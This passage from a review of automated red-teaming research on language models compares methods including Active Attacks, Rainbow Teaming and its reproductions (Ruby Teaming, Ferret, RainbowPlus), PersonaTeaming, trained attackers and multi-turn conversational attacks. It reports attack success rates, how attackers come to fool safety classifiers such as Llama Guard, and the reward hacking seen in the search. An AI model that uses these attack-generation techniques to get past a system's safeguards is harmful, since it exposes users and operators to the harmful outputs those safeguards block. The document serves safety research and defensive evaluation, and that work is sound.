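In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a small language model rewarded when Llama Guard classifies the target's response as harmful. Periodically, the researchers fine-tune the target to refuse the attacks that have worked so far and reset the attacker to its original state. The old attacks then bring little or no reward, which pushes the attacker towards other weaknesses. The variety of its prompts grew for about five rounds of this process and then levelled off.

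Four small models, including Llama 3.2 3B, resisted 99.7% of attacks on average after training on prompts from all the rounds. They resisted 91% after training on prompts from a GFlowNet attacker whose target never changed. Both averages include two weak attack methods that almost never worked even before this training. Against prompts from Active Attacks itself, the models resisted 99.6% after the first kind of training and 72% after the second.

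That is strong evidence that repeated rounds produce better training data, but weaker evidence of how well the finished models would resist new attacks. The tests appear to use prompts written before the final training, like the held-out archives in the Llama 2 experiment. A new attacker trained against the finished models might find more weaknesses.

Yun and colleagues tested one model on six general benchmarks before and after training and found only small changes, several of them improvements. Like GSM8K and MMLU, these benchmarks don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests. Some of the attacker's prompts also look harmless, such as a question about the standard treatment for tetanus. If the classifier wrongly flags a prompt like that and it enters the training data with a refusal attached, the model will learn to refuse harmless questions.

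Repeated rounds can also fail when an attacker that keeps learning without a reset settles on a few tricks. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this with AdvGRPO, and two techniques for keeping the attacker's output varied did not solve it. They suspect that the narrow attacks left gaps in the defender's training. On DAN, a benchmark of jailbreaks unlike those in training, 24% of attacks succeeded against their best defender, compared with 10% against AdvGame's.

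Two further studies examined the narrowing more closely. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs. The study used another model to measure diversity, defined as how much the attacks written for the same harmful request differed in meaning. After 24 updates to the attacker, diversity had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting level. Meanwhile, the attacker's first-try success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so anyone tracking only the success rate would have thought the red teaming was going well.

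The defender's refusal rate on harmless requests rose by at most 3.6 percentage points, but the test had only 56 prompts, so that is two extra refusals. The prompts were also everyday instructions, which are less likely to provoke false refusals than the requests in XSTest.

The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), found that the attacks narrowed even when the defender wasn't learning to block them. Diversity fell sooner in that run, and after 12 updates it was at 50% of its starting level, compared with 89% when the defender also learned. After 24 updates the two runs were close, at 52% and 55%, and in both at least 80% of the attacks in training began with the same four words.

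Tava identifies the reward as the likely cause. The reward counts only successes, and attacks that resemble earlier successes are 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that resemble failures, so the attacker drifts towards what has already worked. There was only one run per condition, so this explanation is plausible but not established. It fits the results of Active Attacks, where the resets and the GFlowNet's preference for variety both counteract the drift.

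Rainbow Teaming should be less prone to this kind of collapse, because its Mutator does not learn from success and its grid keeps a place for every category. Its weakness in repeated rounds would more likely be the fixed grid that Kwon and colleagues point to, since each round would cover the same topics and styles. A developer running more than one round might therefore gain more from adding categories between searches than from repeating the same one.

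## Have other researchers reproduced and improved on the method?

Samvelyan and colleagues withheld their code and the Mutator's instructions, so researchers have to rebuild Rainbow Teaming before they can compare a new method with it. Several groups have done so. Their copies mostly scored far below the 90% or more that the original team reported on Llama models, and the groups' own methods beat these copies by wide margins.

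*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) reports an attack success rate of 74% on Llama 2-chat 7B for its own method and 54% for its reproduction of Rainbow Teaming. Later that year, the same three researchers and a fourth colleague developed Ferret, which reached 95% on Llama 2-chat 7B and 94% on Llama 3-Instruct 8B, compared with 49% and 60% for their reproduction of Rainbow Teaming. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) reports rates between 36% and 47% for its reproduction of Rainbow Teaming on Llama 3.1 8B, using six sets of starting prompts.

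The improvements these groups report (20% for Ruby Teaming, 46% and 34% for Ferret) are in percentage points. The relative increases are 37%, 94% and 57%.

| Version of Rainbow Teaming | Target | Mutator | Starting prompts | Iterations | ASR (evaluator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 2 70B | Written by the Mutator | 2,000 | 92% (GPT-4), 95% (Llama Guard) |
| Ruby Teaming's copy | Llama 2-chat 7B | Mistral 7B | Anthropic dataset | 3,000 | 54% (Llama Guard 2) |
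| Ferret's copy | Llama 2-chat 7B | Mistral 7B | Anthropic dataset | 2,000 | 92% (GPT-4), 49% (Llama Guard 2) |
| Ferret's copy | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Anthropic dataset | 2,000 | 90% (GPT-4), 60% (Llama Guard 2) |
| RainbowPlus's copy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | 100 from each of six datasets | 1,000 | 36–47% (Llama Guard 3) |

### Why the copies scored lower

Ferret's copy is the most informative, because its developers scored the same archives with two evaluators. The copy did almost exactly as well as the original when scored by GPT-4, but far worse when scored by Llama Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's classifier. As in the original experiments, only the Llama Guard evaluator checked the risk category. So the copy probably found successful attacks for nearly every cell, but many of them belonged in a different category.

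Ferret's developers tested this by adding a filter that drops candidate prompts it classifies in the wrong risk category. The ASR according to Llama Guard 2 rose from 49% to 89% on Llama 2 and from 60% to 92% on Llama 3. Part of that rise may be artificial, since Llama Guard 2 was both the filter and the evaluator, and the ASR according to GPT-4 fell to about 80% on both models.

The original archives did well even when the evaluator checked the category, so the original Mutator apparently produced prompts that fit their categories better. Toh and colleagues say they could not precisely reproduce the original results, mainly because their Mutator was a tenth the size of the original. That is plausible, but none of the three groups tested it by running a copy with the larger Mutator. The missing instructions, with their worked examples, could matter just as much.

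Ruby Teaming and Ferret also changed the risk categories, using 11 from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium. Some of these had no counterpart in the original grid. Ruby Teaming's copy of Rainbow Teaming found successful prompts for none of the ten cells for specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice) and only three of the ten for privacy. These two categories account for 13 of the 22 cells that Ruby Teaming gained over the copy.

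The low baselines are therefore poor evidence that Samvelyan and colleagues inflated their results. If anything, Ferret's GPT-4 scores are close to an independent replication of the main result. They also suggest that the method needs a capable Mutator, or a filter, for the grid labels to be meaningful. We can conclude less from RainbowPlus's copy because it differs from the original in every column of the table and has no GPT-4 score.

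Ferret's developers also had to settle the sign in the formula for choosing a cell. They wrote it as

p(z) ∝ e^((1 − F[z])/t)

which favours weak cells and so corrects the apparent misprint in the original.

### One prompt per cell

Each of these three successors tries to get more out of the search than the original does.

Ruby Teaming gives every cell a memory of its three most recent successful prompts. Another model writes a short critique of how well each one drew out the intended kind of harm, and the Mutator receives the prompts and critiques when it next writes a prompt for that cell. After 1,000 iterations, the ASR was 62% with two entries in memory, 65% with three and 49% with four. It is hard to see why a fourth entry would lower the ASR by 16 points, so the results may vary a lot between runs, in which case the 20-point lead over the copy is also uncertain. Toh and colleagues also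 report better diversity, but their two indices measure how evenly the successes are spread over the risk categories, not how much the prompts differ.

In each iteration, Ferret has the Mutator write several candidates, drops those in the wrong category and keeps the one with the highest score. A reward model trained on 24,000 pairs of prompts ranked by harmfulness assigns the scores. Most of Ferret's lead over Rainbow Teaming comes from the category filter. Adding the same filter to a copy of Rainbow Teaming cuts the lead from 46 points to 6 on Llama 2 and from 34 to 2 on Llama 3. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, Ferret scored 95% on Llama 2 and 89% on Llama 3, while the copy without the filter scored 92% and 90%.

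Ferret was somewhat faster, reaching an attack success rate (ASR) of 90% in 299 minutes, compared with 352 for the filtered copy of Rainbow Teaming. Its prompts also transferred a little better to models that the search had not attacked. Across these other Llama models and GPT-4o, the average ASR was 43% for Ferret, 39% for the filtered copy and 31% for the unfiltered one.

RainbowPlus drops the limit of one prompt per cell and keeps every prompt whose response is more than 60% likely to be unsafe, according to a small version of Llama Guard 3. On Llama 3.1 8B, this produced about 8,100 prompts per run instead of 100. For a fairer comparison with Rainbow Teaming, Dang and colleagues also took only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. These prompts had an ASR of 82% to 90%, 40 to 53 points higher than their copy of Rainbow Teaming. The team measured variety only on this reduced set,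 where it was about the same as for the copy, so it is unclear how many of the 8,100 prompts are distinct attacks.

Keeping more prompts is an obvious improvement for a developer who wants training data, but it is less clear whether this finds weaknesses that the original method would miss.

### The cost of comparisons

Dang and colleagues also object to the Judge's pairwise comparisons. When the Judge compares every new candidate with every prompt stored in a cell, the number of comparisons grows with the product of the two counts. Scoring each candidate on its own takes only one evaluation per candidate. The original method doesn't have this problem because it compares each candidate with only one stored prompt.

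RainbowPlus was faster than the copy on Llama 3.1 8B, taking 10.8 hours against 14.8, but slower on two of the other three models. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, RainbowPlus took 8.4 hours, while the copy finished in 1.2 hours with an ASR between 3% and 14%, so the two may not have done comparable amounts of work.

Scoring prompts separately also brings back the reward hacking that Samvelyan and colleagues saw without the Judge. Ferret reports the same problem. When Llama Guard 2 chose the prompts, the ASR was 100% on both Llama models according to Llama Guard 2, but 78% and 76% according to GPT-4. However, Ferret reports less favourable results than the original team did for a Judge that compares prompts. It scored 89% on Llama 3 but only 75% on Llama 2, slightly worse than the version it was supposed to improve on.

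RainbowPlus is open to the same criticism. A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 guided its search, and the 8-billion-parameter version measured the result. The two classifiers probably make some of the same mistakes, and Dang and colleagues did not use an unrelated evaluator in this comparison.

On HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, RainbowPlus had an average ASR of 81% over 12 models, compared with 77% for the best competitor, AutoDAN-Turbo. The gap was much larger on Llama 2-chat 7B, at 79% against 36%, but RainbowPlus did worse on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, at 6% against 20.5%. The overall result is encouraging, but the comparison is not like for like, because RainbowPlus had ten candidates for each request and needed only one to succeed, and the competitors' figures for the open models come from earlier papers.

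### Who chooses the categories?

Like Samvelyan and colleagues, Dang and colleagues name the hand-designed grid as a limitation. Later researchers have tried adding another source of variety, changing what the grid describes, or removing the grid.

In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that human red-teamers find different problems depending on who they are. Their method, PersonaTeaming, adds a step to RainbowPlus in which the Mutator rewrites a prompt as an expert attacker or an ordinary user would. This persona can be fixed, or a model can invent one to suit the prompt and keep it if it seems to fit at least as well as the current one.

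RainbowPlus alone had an attack success rate (ASR) of 11% in this experiment. The best fixed persona, a historical revisionist, raised it to 28%, and the advertised 144% improvement refers to this relative increase. The other three fixed personas reached only 13% to 18%. The historical revisionist also made the prompts more alike, and it overlaps with the "historical scenarios" style already in the grid, so it may not have widened the search much. Invented expert personas look more promising, with an ASR of 23% and no loss of variety.

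GPT-4o served as Mutator, Target and Judge throughout, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about Llama. Deng and colleagues also warn that the personas can be stereotypes and do not reproduce what people with those backgrounds would try.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) differs from Rainbow Teaming by evolving attack strategies instead of the wording of prompts. Each candidate is a combination of choices, such as a type of framing and a way of encoding the text, and the program builds the prompt from templates. The grid combines six strategies, six encodings and six bands of length into 216 cells, and the search filled 36 of them. A developer can easily see which combinations a model fails on. Mitra contrasts this with Rainbow Teaming, which he mistakenly describes as searching a learned embedding space, when its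 grid also consists of named categories.

The evidence for the method is thin. Every attack used the same generic harmful request, and none of the four targets was a Llama model. The judge mostly looked for refusal phrases, and was wrong about 12% of the time in a manual check of 50 responses. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may still be useful to other researchers. The model gave ambiguous answers to every strategy, so all its cells had the same score and the search had no way to improve. A low score from an evolutionary search can therefore mean either that the model is safe or that the search got stuck.

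In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) use no predefined categories. Their program groups similar prompts into "species" as it runs and usually picks parents from within these groups. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with two measures of similarity and two ways of forming groups. They ran each of the four combinations, and a version without species, ten times with 2,000 prompts per run.

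The outcome depended heavily on the measure of similarity. One of the grouping methods links prompts in chains, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three can end up in one species even if A and C have little in common. In a preliminary test, 1.7% of grouped prompts were off-topic for their species when the measure was based on sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), compared with 81% when it was based on whether one prompt logically implies the other.

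In the full runs, the second combination usually collapsed into one dominant species, yet it tied for the highest typical score. The chain method scored higher than the alternative with both measures, but the differences could be due to chance. In every version, the best prompts became more alike over time.

Without the categories, someone still has to decide what counts as a different attack, and that decision is harder to inspect in a similarity measure than in a list of ten categories. Shelar and Desell did not compare their program with Rainbow Teaming, so it is unclear which approach finds more attacks.

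### Training the attacker

Unlike Rainbow Teaming's Mutator, a trained attacker can, in principle, keep what it has learned and write new attacks cheaply.

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) prefer this approach because Rainbow Teaming relies on carefully written instructions, expert-designed categories and human-written starting prompts. The objection about starting prompts applies only to the February 2024 version, but the other two still hold.

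Zhao and colleagues keep their attacker from repeating whatever works by treating attack success as a constraint. The attacker's prompts must on average draw responses above a chosen level of harm. Beyond that level only variety and fluency count, so a response scored at 0.96 is worth no more than one at 0.83. The program raises the weight on harm when the attacks fall short and lowers it when they succeed. It measures novelty against the most similar earlier prompts, because the average distance to a long history hardly changes with each new prompt. Zhao and colleagues report more varied attacks than earlier reinforcement-learning methods at similar success rates. They also found that an earlier method with fixed weights lost much of its success against better-defended Llama models.

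Researchers at OpenAI published a related method in 2024. One model proposes varied goals for the attacks, and training over several steps rewards the attacker for differing from its own previous attempts.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine a trained attacker with Rainbow Teaming's grid. They train four small attackers based on GPT-2, give each its own share of the attack styles, and store the prompts in a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles. The reward for a prompt x, written for category c and style s, is

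r(c, s, x) = E[p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)]

Here y is the target's response, the first two factors are the probabilities that the attack has the intended category and style, and the last is the probability that the response is unsafe. The reward is high only if all three probabilities are high. This addresses a weakness found in reproductions of Rainbow Teaming, where a prompt could succeed in a cell it did not belong in.

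Wang and colleagues report gains of about 26% in total score across the grid and 28% in the share of cells covered, but the comparison is with other ways of training an attacker, not with Rainbow Teaming. Their targets included Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B. They also say methods that search for individual prompts often become repetitive and transfer poorly. That seems too strong for Rainbow Teaming, whose prompts transferred fairly well to GPT-4o, and trained attackers were severely repetitive in Tava's experiments.

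In a more direct comparison by Kwon and colleagues, trained attackers did much better than a copy of Rainbow Teaming. Trained attackers may well be stronger, but this copy has the same problem as the others, because the team had to write its own instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using Rainbow Teaming's prompts as starting data for their attackers.

### Conversations, and a second FERRET

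All the methods so far test a single message, although real users can send several. *RedTWIZ* (2025) adapts the grids of Rainbow Teaming and Ferret to conversations. Each of the grid's 100 cells holds a set of prompts for several turns, and the search mainly looks for prompts that make the target write malicious code.

Meta has also moved to red teaming through conversations. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) presents a "Framework for Expansion Reliant Red Teaming", which is easy to confuse with the 2024 Ferret. The paper cites neither that method nor Rainbow Teaming, and its system has no grid. An attacking model improves its opening messages by learning from a log of its earlier attempts, extends each message into a conversation of up to three turns with text and images, and can create new attack strategies.

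Its ASR on Llama 4 Maverick was 21.7%, compared with 18.1% for GOAT, an earlier Meta method for conversational attacks. The 21.7% can't be compared directly with Rainbow Teaming's 92% on Llama 2, because it is a share of all 3,900 conversations the system produced, whereas the 92% counts only the prompts that survived Rainbow Teaming's search.

Mehrabi and colleagues also had trained experts label 1,000 of the conversations, ten times as many responses as people labelled for Rainbow Teaming. The experts found violations in 27.4%, more than Llama Guard had. On single messages, they found violations in 6% of a sample of 250, less than the 13.7% Llama Guard had reported for the full set. Mehrabi and colleagues say that the human labels agree with the automated results, and both do put the same method ahead. But Llama Guard seems to have missed violations in conversations and overcounted them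 in single messages, so checking it against human labels on one kind of attack may not validate it on another.
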